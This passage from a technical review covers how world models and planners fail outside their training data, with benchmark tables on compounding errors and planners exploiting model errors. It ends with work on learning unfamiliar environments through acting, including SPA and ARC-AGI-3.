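| TwoRoom | 89.3 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 100 |
| TR-Route (free) | 80.7 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 100 |
| Push-T | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 43.3 | 5.3 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T (free) | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 4.0 | 70.7 |
| Push-T Antigoal (contact) | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 81.3 |
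| Insert-Peg | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 63.3 | 2.4 | 74.0 |
| Avoid-Peg (free) | 28.0 | 74.0 | 37.3 | 68.7 | 35.3 | 92.0 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 18.7 | 9.3 | 16.7 |
| Cube | 30.7 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 30.7 | 10.7 | 30.0 |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 7.3 | 75.3 | 88.7 | 48.7 | 6.0 | 95.3 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27.3 | 52.0 | 55.3 | 34.7 | 7.3 | 18.7 |

All three models given true states did at least as well on every free-movement variant as on the corresponding training task, but worse on every contact variant. The largest drop was for the peg, from 74.0% for putting it in to 16.7% for pulling it out. Better vision would not have helped there, because these models already had the exact positions.

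This pattern fits the account of local mechanisms, but the true-state models also handled pairs that could be rare in training. The researchers checked each factor and each action only separately, so even a simple pair such as "far left of the block" and "move left" might have had few examples. The models probably coped because free movement follows a simple rule. The agent's next position is roughly its current position plus the action, and a model that has learned this addition does not need training examples of every pair. The motion of a peg jammed at an angle in a slot follows no comparably simple rule.

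Prediction errors show the same pattern. For the true-state transformer in the table, the error after five simulator steps was 1.2 times as large on Avoid-T as on Push-T, but 476 times as large on Stack-T. The error on Push-T was tiny, so the second ratio makes the error on Stack-T seem worse than it is. However, Nam and colleagues did not train any models on the variants, so part of the drop may not be due to new combinations. For example, pulling out a peg may be harder to predict and plan than putting one in.

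The image models can also fail because of their encoders. LeWorldModel failed on Avoid-T, while a true-state model with the same type of predictor, trained on the same task, succeeded every time. Familiar factors can combine into an unfamiliar picture, and an encoder that represents the picture incorrectly gives the predictor the wrong starting state. This failure is avoidable, since Sensorimotor World Model kept its success rate on Avoid-T. Its extra training task, recovering the action, may have made its encoding preserve what actions change. However, it also receives one past frame while LeWorldModel receives three, so the extra task may not explain the difference. The extra task also did not prevent it from failing on Stack-T or Extract-Peg.

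A model can also predict more accurately on one task than on another yet plan less successfully, or the reverse. LeWorldModel, DriftWorld and IRASim all predicted 25 steps ahead more accurately on TR-Route than on TwoRoom, but their success rates were lower. Sensorimotor World Model's error over the same span was more than 100 times higher on Cube-Hop than on Cube, but its success rate was slightly higher. Planning requires the model to rank candidate plans in a useful order, and in open space many different routes reach the goal.

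### Learning what the expert usually does

In Push-T recordings, an agent that is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model can therefore fit the recordings by learning that agents out there approach the block, without learning what the individual actions do. In the extreme case, the expert's action is a fixed function $\pi_E(z)$ of the state. If $T^*$ is the true dynamics, the model

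$$\hat T(z, a) = T^*(z, \pi_E(z))$$

has zero error on the recordings, although it ignores the action $a$ completely. When a planner asks what would happen if the agent moved away from the block, this model predicts that the agent will approach it.

Novel combinations reveal the errors of a model that makes the same prediction for different actions. If two familiar actions lead from the same state to different outcomes, the model must be wrong about at least one of them.

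Nam and colleagues looked for partial versions of this failure by measuring *action sensitivity*. They kept a recorded state $s$ fixed, replaced the recorded action $a$ with each action $a'$ from a fixed set $\mathcal A_{\text{cf}}$, and measured how far the model's internal representation $\phi$ moved:

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A_{\text{cf}}|} \sum_{a' \in \mathcal A_{\text{cf}}} \lVert \phi(s, a) - \phi(s, a') \rVert_2.$$

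Suppose the recorded action moves the agent 2 cm to the right, and the two replacements are standing still and moving 2 cm to the left. If $\phi$ were simply the predicted position, a correct model's prediction would shift by 2 cm and 4 cm, for a score of 3. A model that had learned only the expert's habit would score 0.

In all four training tasks, sensitivity was lower in states where the task left the expert little choice, such as when the agent in TwoRoom was heading for the gap. This suggests that the model relied partly on the expert's habits there, but does not prove it, because a low score can be correct. When the agent is pressed against a wall, for example, several actions have the same result. The true-state results on Avoid-T also show that biased recordings do not necessarily make a model rely on the expert's habits.

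Larger models have similar trouble. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, trained six robot video models on expert demonstrations and had them predict the results of 1,750 action sequences, most of which were not what the expert had done in that state. They replayed the same actions in a simulator to get the true outcomes. All six models made larger errors in the arm's path for the non-expert actions, by 1.0 to 3.5 cm on a measure that combines position and rotation. Some of the videos looked plausible but showed a movement that had not been commanded.

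Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, relate the problem to a limit set by the data. Their score $\hat I$ is the amount by which a model's prediction error falls when it knows the action, compared with averaging its predictions over the actions that the policy might have taken. They prove that

$$\hat I \le I(A; S' \mid S),$$

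where the right-hand side is the information that the next state $S'$ carries about the action $A$, given the current state $S$. Suppose that left and right lead to clearly different states. An expert who goes each way half the time gives a limit of 1 bit. One who goes right nine times out of ten gives 0.47 bits, and one who always goes right gives 0.

Bateman and colleagues conclude that a bigger model cannot make up for narrow data, and they propose collecting more informative actions. The theorem is a little weaker than that, because it only limits a score measured on the same mix of states and actions as the data, where even a perfect model scores 0 if the expert never varies. A model with the right inductive bias may still respond correctly to other actions, as the true-state models did in free movement, but nobody could tell this from the expert's recordings.

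### Keeping the rules and choosing good moves

The systems in AnyGoal predict outcomes and leave the choice of action to a planner. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested novel combinations in a system that chooses actions directly. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate the chess program Stockfish on about 525 million positions from online games. The transformer receives one position and outputs a move without search, and nothing forces the move to be legal.

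Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions in which one side had more pieces of some type than it starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The researchers then tested the model on these positions and on stranger ones, some of which had shuffled starting line-ups, including those of a popular variant called Chess960. The most extreme boards gave White two to four rooks and up to 15 knights against a lone black king.

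| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
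| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model mostly kept to the rules even on boards unlike anything in its training data. The local-mechanism account likely explains why. Whether a knight may jump to a square depends on where the knight stands and what is on the square. The rest of the board matters only if the move would leave the player's own king open to capture. A third queen moves like the first, so most of the local inputs were familiar.

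The errors also fit this explanation. In the 1,000 puzzles with unusual pieces, the model made four illegal moves, each time moving a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. Avoiding this error requires taking account of the king, the shielding piece and the attacker together. The model usually avoided it, as 342 of the puzzles contained such a piece.

Familiar parts help much less in choosing the best move, which can depend on the whole board. On the boards crowded with knights and rooks, the model's move matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. That figure probably understates how well it played, because White is so far ahead on these boards that many moves should win, and the test counted only one as correct. But the model's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time, so it had clearly not adapted well.

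It is risky to compare agreement rates between types of position, because a puzzle usually has one good move while a starting position has several. The fairest comparison is between the two sets of puzzles, where the model's agreement rate fell by less than three percentage points. The model could therefore find strong moves, not just legal ones, in mildly unusual positions.

The transformer's openings in Chess960 look more like habit. The shuffled line-up changes which first moves are good, and Stockfish varied its choice accordingly. Stockfish advanced the pawn on the c-file or d-file two squares in 28% of the starting positions, while the transformer did so in 72%. This resembles the world models that learned what the expert usually does, although the transformer was trained only to imitate the expert.

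Full games require a strategy that works over many moves. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the transformer scored 61% of the available points at standard chess and 36% at Chess960. Stockfish searches from whatever position it is given, so shuffling the starting line-up has little effect on its play. On the website Lichess, the transformer's ratings for the two games were almost the same, at 1,550 and 1,571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and so play less well at Chess960. However, the opponents differed between the two games, so the ratings are not a controlled comparison.

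The Horde variant changes the goal as well as the starting pieces. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The transformer still made legal moves about 96% of the time, but it scored only 15% and finished last in its tournament. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. The researchers observed that, as Black, it had learned the value of capturing pieces. Capturing is usually good in ordinary chess too, so the transformer may have carried over a tendency that also suited the new goal.

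## How simulation errors arise outside the training data

A world model's wrong predictions can look just as plausible as its right ones. Rollouts and planning make these errors more harmful, because each step of a rollout builds on earlier predictions and a planner acts on whichever plan looks best.

### Errors compound

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step of a rollout and never recovers. The probability that the rollout is still right after $n$ steps is $0.99^n$, which is 0.78 for 25 steps and 0.37 for 100. Errors can accumulate faster in real rollouts, because after one wrong prediction the model may have to continue from a state that never occurs in its training data, where another error is more likely.

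Many errors start small and grow. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps, the total is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + \cdots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1} \qquad (L \neq 1).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives essentially this rate of growth. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 cm, the limit on the error after 25 steps is 0.9 cm for $L = 0.9$, 2.5 cm for $L = 1$ and 9.8 cm for $L = 1.1$. After 100 steps, the limit is still below 1 cm for $L = 0.9$, but for $L = 1.1$ it exceeds 100 metres, which is too large to be useful.

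How quickly the error grows depends on both the situation and the model. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four models on simulated physics. The error of one model, MoSim, started fairly low but then grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed much less. MoSim predicts each state only from the one before, which may leave it little chance to correct earlier errors. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

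Errors in the total predicted reward can grow faster than errors in the state. If the state error grows by the same amount at each step and the error in each predicted reward is proportional to it, a rollout four times as long has about 16 times the total reward error. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound that grows with the square of the rollout length.

Model-predictive control limits how much prediction errors compound by starting each new plan from a real observation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes such corrections as useful but concludes that no remedy eliminates the problem. For example, replanning cannot help once a badly predicted push has sent a block off the table.

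### Planners pick overrated plans

Suppose the robot can choose between three plans:

| Plan | Real chance of success | Predicted chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One push across the middle of the table | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Two pushes with a turn between them | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| One hard push along the edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |

The planner picks the push along the edge, which has the highest predicted chance of success but the lowest real chance. The prediction errors average zero, so testing the model on randomly chosen plans would show no bias. The bias arises because the planner chooses the plan with the highest prediction, and it grows as the planner compares more plans. If all plans are equally good and the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-looking of three plans is overrated by 0.08 on average, and the best-looking of 300 by 0.29.

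Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect during a search. They ran the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates per round and tested the current plan in a simulator after every round. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door into another room. With the DINO-WM model, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. In the 30-round search, the planner found a working plan at some point for 122 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them.

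In seven of the 13 tested combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The AnyGoal planner searched for just as long, which may explain some of its failures.

Restricting the planner to familiar actions only partly solves the problem. When Tian and colleagues kept every action within the range of the training data, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 37% on Wall but stayed at 16% in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Nearly all the actions in the cube task were already within range, but the planner had combined them into sequences that the model mispredicted.

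Planners also differ in how readily they exploit the world model's errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tested a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions in the direction that most improves the predicted outcome. In a maze called PointMaze, this planner reduced the predicted distance to the goal but not the real distance. The cross-entropy method reduced both. Tian and colleagues likewise found that the cross-entropy method lost no solved problems on PointMaze, but the method's results on Wall show that it is not robust in general.

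### MuZero away from its own play

The policy that generated a model's training data is its *behaviour policy*. For MuZero, this is the policy that it follows when it plays with search. He and colleagues tested how well MuZero's model evaluates other policies in three environments without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they measured the error

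$$\left| \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat r_{t+k} \right|,$$

where $r$ is the real reward, $\hat r$ the predicted one and $\gamma$ the discount factor.

The error grew with the number of steps even for the behaviour policy, although the researchers tested predictions no further ahead than those the model made in training. They then evaluated every possible sequence of four or eight actions, depending on the environment, and found larger errors for sequences the behaviour policy was less likely to choose.

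These errors limit how far planning can improve a policy. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors when evaluating the same agent's later policies. A search cannot reliably find a better policy if the model mispredicts how well that policy performs.

He and colleagues also made MuZero plan from scratch, giving every move the same initial probability and estimating the values of later positions by random play inside the model. This failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics.

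Restoring MuZero's learned move preferences improved the search. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, they made more difference with the learned model than with the true dynamics. As in AlphaZero, the preferences make the search more efficient, but they also steer it towards actions that the behaviour policy would take, where MuZero's model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, the sequences that the search explored had smaller errors when it used the learned preferences, which supported this explanation.

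An older experiment shows that MuZero generalises much better to new levels than to new tasks. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained it on 500 levels of each of 16 video games. On new levels it scored 0.50 out of 1, compared with 0.36 for a similar agent without a model. An agent that learned a model but did not plan with it scored 0.45, so most of the gain came from the effect of learning the model on the network's internal representation. On a set of robot-arm tasks, MuZero succeeded 97.6% of the time on the ten it had trained on but only 26.5% of the time on new ones.

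Anand and colleagues suggest that the training data were biased towards the training tasks and that MuZero's internal state mainly kept information relevant to those tasks' rewards. But the agent also had to discover what was rewarded in each new task, so an inaccurate model may not be the main reason for the drop in performance.

### Three types of failure and three warning signals

Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on 200 of 210 simulated tasks and kept ten for testing. The tasks range from robot control to arcade games. They identified three types of failure:

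- *Perceptual errors* occur before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model might reconstruct it with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from training.
- With *ignored actions*, the model predicts much the same future whatever the action, as a model does when it has learned only an expert's habits.
- In *scene divergence*, a rollout comes to include impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

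They also developed three warning signals that need no knowledge of the true outcome. One decodes a predicted state $\hat z$ into an image, encodes the image again and measures the difference:

$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z)) \rVert.$$

Another signal measures how much the predicted frame changes between the passes that remove noise from it. The third measures how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. Busy scenes raise all three signals, so the researchers divided each one by the typical amount of motion. Each signal then had a correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error on 9,000 sequences kept out of training.

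Those sequences came from the 200 training tasks, so the result shows that the signals work on new instances of those tasks, but not whether they work on new tasks. The amount of motion alone was about as good as the signals at identifying tasks where the rollouts were no better than repeating the last frame. Motion scored 0.93 and the signals scored 0.92 to 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signals were better at identifying tasks where the model ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80 for motion.

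Hansen and Wang then used the model to plan in the ten unseen tasks, both without further training and after training it on 50 trajectories per task from various sources. In one version, the system chose its own trajectories by searching for high $u_r$.

| How the system acted in the unseen tasks | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Random actions, no planning | 0.118 |
| Planning, zero-shot | 0.276 |
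| Planning after training on recordings of doing nothing | 0.163 |
| Planning after training on random actions | 0.228 |
| Planning after training on self-chosen trajectories | 0.325 |
| Planning after training on expert data | 0.362 |
| Planning after training on human play | 0.362 |
| Planning after training on all these data | 0.390 |

With only three attempts per task, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, training on random actions lowered the score from 0.276 to 0.228, even though it made the predicted images far more accurate. The zero-shot rollouts were much less accurate than repeating the last frame, while the rollouts after training were more accurate. Hansen and Wang point out that random actions do not guarantee broad coverage and that planning towards a goal uses only a narrow range of states. Average accuracy can therefore improve without improving the predictions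 that planning depends on.

### Missing data or the wrong model

Hansen and Wang conclude that these failures are mainly a problem of data coverage. In their experiments, better data reduced all three types of failure. Sampling the training tasks equally, which gave more weight to tasks with short recordings, improved the rollouts and lowered all three warning signals even without new data. But they kept the model's design fixed, so they could not measure how much the design matters. They also leave open whether their findings hold for much larger models or for real robots.

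Incorrect training data can also cause simulation errors, so coverage cannot be the whole explanation. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mismatch in the data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the recorded images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and the planner exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. After further training with corrected positions, the planner's success rate rose from 39% to 82%. The same amount of training on the original positions barely helped.

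Agrawal and colleagues tried to fill the gaps in coverage by running their gradient-based planner's action sequences in the true simulator and adding the real outcomes to the training data, but this did not improve planning. Planning improved when they trained the model on slightly altered versions of its existing recordings, with each alteration chosen to increase the model's prediction error. This made the predicted outcome change more smoothly as the actions changed, so the planner was less likely to get stuck on a bad plan.

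A network's design can also limit how fast errors grow. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses *layer normalisation*, which rescales a layer's $k$ outputs to a fixed overall size. If $W$ contains the weights that turn those outputs into a change of state, one step can move the predicted state by at most $\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W\rVert$, and $H$ steps by at most $H\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W\rVert$. In a simulated running task, predictions diverged after about ten steps without this normalisation but stayed bounded with it, though bounded predictions can still be wrong.

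The benefit of a design change can also depend on the amount of training data. Anand and colleagues gave MuZero the extra task of predicting its own future internal states. With 500 training levels per game, this raised its score on new levels from 0.50 to 0.64, but such additions hardly helped with only ten training levels per game.

Coverage is the better explanation when the data do not reveal a rule, as with the hidden magnet. It explains less when a model can infer the rule from limited data, as the AnyGoal models with exact positions did for free movement. Calling coverage the root cause of all such errors is therefore too strong, although collecting better data may often be the most effective remedy.

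### Ensembles, pessimism and short rollouts

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained separately on the same data. They tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to disagree where there is little, so their disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty. Ni and colleagues calculate it as the standard deviation of the models' predictions $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_N$:

$$U(s,a) = \operatorname{std}\{\mu_1(s,a), \ldots, \mu_N(s,a)\}.$$

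*Pessimistic planning* subtracts a multiple of this disagreement, $\lambda U$, from the predicted reward. In the earlier example, suppose the models disagree by 0.05 about the push across the middle, 0.1 about the two pushes and 0.3 about the push along the edge. With $\lambda = 1$, the plans score 0.55, 0.3 and 0.4. The planner now picks the push across the middle, which is actually the best plan.

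Ensembles take more computation to train and run, and small ones may not be enough. On 12 sets of recordings from simulated walking, hopping and running robots, the average score of the agent that Ni and colleagues built fell from 80.1 with 100 models to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five. Models trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. On Wall, penalising disagreement among five models raised success only from 39% to 61%, possibly because all five learned from the same incorrect positions.

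Pessimism, like the limits on how far V-JEPA 2-AC's arm could move, can rule out unfamiliar actions that would have worked. In an example from Ni and colleagues, an agent chooses between two slot machines, but the recordings cover only one, which pays out half the time. A large enough penalty makes the agent choose that machine for ever, even if the other pays out 90% of the time. On the simulated robots, small penalties barely changed the average score, while the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. But the effect varied a lot, and on one set of recordings a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

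Short rollouts leave less time for errors to compound, but the system then has to estimate everything that happens afterwards. After $H$ steps, an agent's estimate of the total reward is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j\, \hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H\, \hat Q,$$

where $\hat Q$ is its estimate of the value of what follows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight on $\hat Q$ is 0.95 after five steps and 0.13 after 200. An agent without a pessimism penalty can easily overestimate $\hat Q$ for unfamiliar actions, and a short rollout relies heavily on that estimate.

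Ni and colleagues therefore stopped a rollout only when the ensemble's disagreement exceeded the highest level found in the training data, and many rollouts ran for hundreds of steps. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the training data shortened the rollouts and reduced the average score from 80.1 to 22.5. Most other methods combine short rollouts with pessimism, and the best of them scored 83.6, so this result does not show that long rollouts are always better.

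### Detecting errors in a chosen plan

A warning signal that works on ordinary predictions may fail on the plans a planner selects. Tian and colleagues tested several scores computed from the predicted states alone, such as their distance from the nearest training data. On Wall and the cube task, none of these scores distinguished failing plans from successful ones much better than chance. The planner had picked every plan because its predicted ending looked like the goal, so the predicted endings of failing plans looked normal too. Tian and colleagues did not test Hansen and Wang's three signals, whose high correlations were measured on recorded actions, not on optimised plans.

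Tian and colleagues had more success with a check that compares a plan's actions with the states predicted to follow from them. They trained a small network to infer, from two successive states, the total action between them. If a plan contains a push of 3 units but the predicted states look like the result of a push of 2, the mismatch counts against the plan. With this penalty, success on Wall rose from 39% to 76% without any change to the world model. When the planner stopped after ten rounds and could replan once, success rose only from 88% to 89%. The check can also reduce success where planners rarely exploit errors, as in one case where it fell from 67% to 52%.

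*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) also compared actions with predicted states, and in its tests the comparison detected errors no better than chance. Those tests used ordinary predictions, though, and a model's wrong predictions often still match the action it received. A planner's search favours overrated plans, so it may produce mismatches that are rare in ordinary predictions.

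One method trains a network on real transitions to recognise which states can follow the current one. When given a correct and an incorrect prediction, the network rated the incorrect one as less plausible 80% of the time in the Wall environment and 69% in PointMaze. It could also locate the wrong parts of the image, but using it to correct predictions reduced the error by only 6% and 3%, respectively. The method cannot correct a wrong prediction that is itself a possible state. For example, if a block should stop at 40 cm and the world model predicts 44 cm, the network has no reason to rate the prediction as implausible, because a block could be at 44 cm.

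Language models that simulate outcomes in text make similar errors. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested them with questions about small grid worlds, chess positions and records of work in a computer terminal. In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 incorrectly answered 0.4% of questions about directly visible facts, but 25.3% of questions about causes and future outcomes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 3.7% and 20.1%. Letting it reason at length raised the second figure to 25.2%.

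For other questions, the correct answer was that the available information did not settle the matter. GPT-5.5 got 0.1% of these questions wrong in the grid worlds, but 23.1% wrong in the terminal. A model that answers such questions correctly in a simple environment may therefore fail to do so in a more realistic one.

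## How systems learn an unfamiliar environment while acting in it

Pessimism keeps a system away from actions whose results it cannot predict. That makes sense if it can never collect more data, but a system acting in its environment can try an action, see what happens and correct its world model. Unless someone explains a new rule to it, such as the effect of the magnet hidden under the table, the system can learn the rule only in this way.

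### The loop

Ying and colleagues call the process *world model induction*. A system explores, revises its model to fit what it observed, plans with the revised model, and acts on the plan. It then compares the result with its prediction and repeats the loop if the two differ.

The robot described earlier expected its block to slide 4 cm per unit of push, but a push of 2.8 units moved the block only 9.8 cm, to the 29.8 cm mark. Model-predictive control alone plans the next push with the same wrong figure, which leaves the block at 38.7 cm. A system that also revises its model divides 9.8 by 2.8 and replaces the 4 with 3.5. Its next push is then 2.91 units, which puts the block at 40 cm. The corrected figure also improves later pushes.

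Adjusting a number is easy compared with finding a missing rule, where the system has to choose between explanations. Ying and colleagues describe the choice with Bayes' rule,

$$P(\Omega \mid e) \propto P(e \mid \Omega)\,P(\Omega),$$

where $\Omega$ is a candidate world model and $e$ is the new evidence. Suppose that on a new table an iron-cored block drifts to the right. The table may slope (prior probability 0.8) or hide a magnet (0.2). Both explanations predict the drift, so pushing the same block again teaches the robot nothing about which is correct. A plain wooden block should drift on a slope, say 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time if the cause is a magnet. If it goes straight, the probability of a magnet rises from 0.2 to 0.69, and after a second straight run to 0.95. Two well-chosen pushes settle what a hundred repetitions of the first could not.

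The priors come from more general knowledge. Ying and colleagues distinguish a model of one particular environment from abstract principles, such as that magnets attract iron, which hold across many environments. Without this abstract knowledge, the robot would not have selected a wooden block to test.

Ensembles offer a cruder way to choose experiments. An exploring planner adds the models' disagreement to the predicted reward, whereas a pessimistic one subtracts it. In the earlier example with three plans, this moves the hard push along the edge of the table from second place to a clear first. The push may also send the block onto the floor, so exploration suits environments where mistakes do little harm. Hansen and Wang's world model explored similarly, by collecting trajectories likely to expose its own errors, and it needed only 50 of these trajectories per task.

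A system can keep what it learns in three places. It can update its network's weights, which usually takes many examples but leaves a lasting skill. It can keep a record in its *context*, the text or other input the network reads before each action. This takes effect immediately, but the system loses what it learned if the record is removed. Or it can write the environment's rules as a program and run it to make predictions.

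### Updating the weights

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean, can adapt its weights to a single problem. If ordinary search fails, it generates a huge number of variants of the problem, such as special cases and simplified versions, and trains on them by reinforcement learning before returning to the original. It solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, some of them only after days of computation. Each problem is a new instance or a novel combination within a familiar environment, because the rules of Lean never change and Lean checks every attempt. AlphaProof can practise on this scale because the practice happens entirely inside the computer.

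Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL*, taught language models environments they handled badly. They used Sokoban on a 6-by-6 grid, FrozenLake, in which the player crosses ice without falling into a hole, and 4-by-4 Sudoku with six blanks. They named the method SPA, for Self Play Agent, although the model plays alone and not against a copy of itself. It has four steps:

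1. The model plays freely. Before each action, it writes down the current state and predicts the next one.
2. The researchers replace both descriptions with the true states from the game.
3. The model trains on the corrected transcripts and so learns what its actions do.
4. Reinforcement learning then trains it to win.

The models also had trouble reading the board. On Sokoban boards written as rows of symbols, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a *perplexity* of 163.9. This means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 164 equally likely symbols, though each square has only seven possible contents. SPA therefore adds the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the text, which lowered the perplexity to 19.6.

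The next table gives the percentage success rates of this model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as pass@1 and then pass@8 (at least one success in eight attempts). VAGEN is an earlier method that rewards correct descriptions and predictions during reinforcement learning itself. Chen and colleagues gave VAGEN the coordinates too.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 / 47.3 | 17.2 / 49.2 | 1.6 / 11.3 |
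| Reinforcement learning | 25.6 / 34.0 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| The same, with coordinates | 52.7 / 53.9 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 39.1 / 72.3 |
| VAGEN | 44.5 / 50.0 | 37.7 / 43.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SPA, all four steps | 59.8 / 69.5 | 70.9 / 75.0 | 59.6 / 94.9 |

Most of the gain in Sokoban, from 25.6% to 59.8%, comes from the coordinates rather than the world model. Coordinates alone account for 27.1 of the 34.2 points. In FrozenLake, learning the transitions contributes more, adding 43.3 points compared with 5.5 from coordinates. Chen and colleagues also tried the third step without training the model on the current and next states and found no improvement, so extra practice does not explain the gain.

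Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a Sokoban puzzle on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in eight attempts. SPA raised both figures. This is better evidence of new ability than most of the language-model self-play experiments offer, but eight attempts are too few to be sure, because a model that solves a puzzle one time in twenty has only a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

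Sokoban's rules are widely described online, so the model was probably less familiar with the notation and the practical consequences of each move than with the rules. SPA also trained a separate model for each game, over 1,000 training steps, each using several playthroughs per puzzle. SPA can learn an unfamiliar environment, but it needs thousands of playthroughs.

### Learning with fixed weights

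AdA, a Google DeepMind agent from 2023, could adapt to a new task within a few attempts. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on a vast range of generated 3D tasks, many with hidden rules about what happens when certain objects touch. It had several attempts at each task and a memory that lasted across them, so it earned a high reward by discovering the rules early and using them later. With its weights frozen, it improved on new tasks from the same generator about as quickly as people did. This fast adaptation required billions of training steps beforehand, and the new tasks mostly recombined kinds of rules that it had already practised discovering.

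Large language models can adapt in their context without this sort of special training. The best-known test of whether they do is a set of 135 small games, described by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or select a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The prompt contains little more than a statement that this is a game and the aim is to win.

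Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random play occasionally solves it (about once in 355 tries in one game), and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural symbols, and built the games from ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and other creatures with goals. They also wrote programs that solve the games. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as their two separate solutions combined.

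By the standards of this test, learning quickly means taking few actions. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, give a completed level $l$ the score

$$S_l = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right),$$

where $a_l$ is the number of actions the AI system took and $h_l$ the number taken by a typical successful person on a first try. (For four or five successful people, it is the third fastest.) Uncompleted levels score 0. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a system matches people on the first three of five levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the last. Its score is $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25)/15$, or 47%. Reasoning and running code are free, since only actions in the game count.

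ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* bases the human standard on supervised sessions with 458 participants. ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one, but only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games reached the end. A system that scores 100% therefore does far better than a randomly chosen participant, who would probably fail more than half the games.

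### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5% on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for official results and does not publish. On November 17, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

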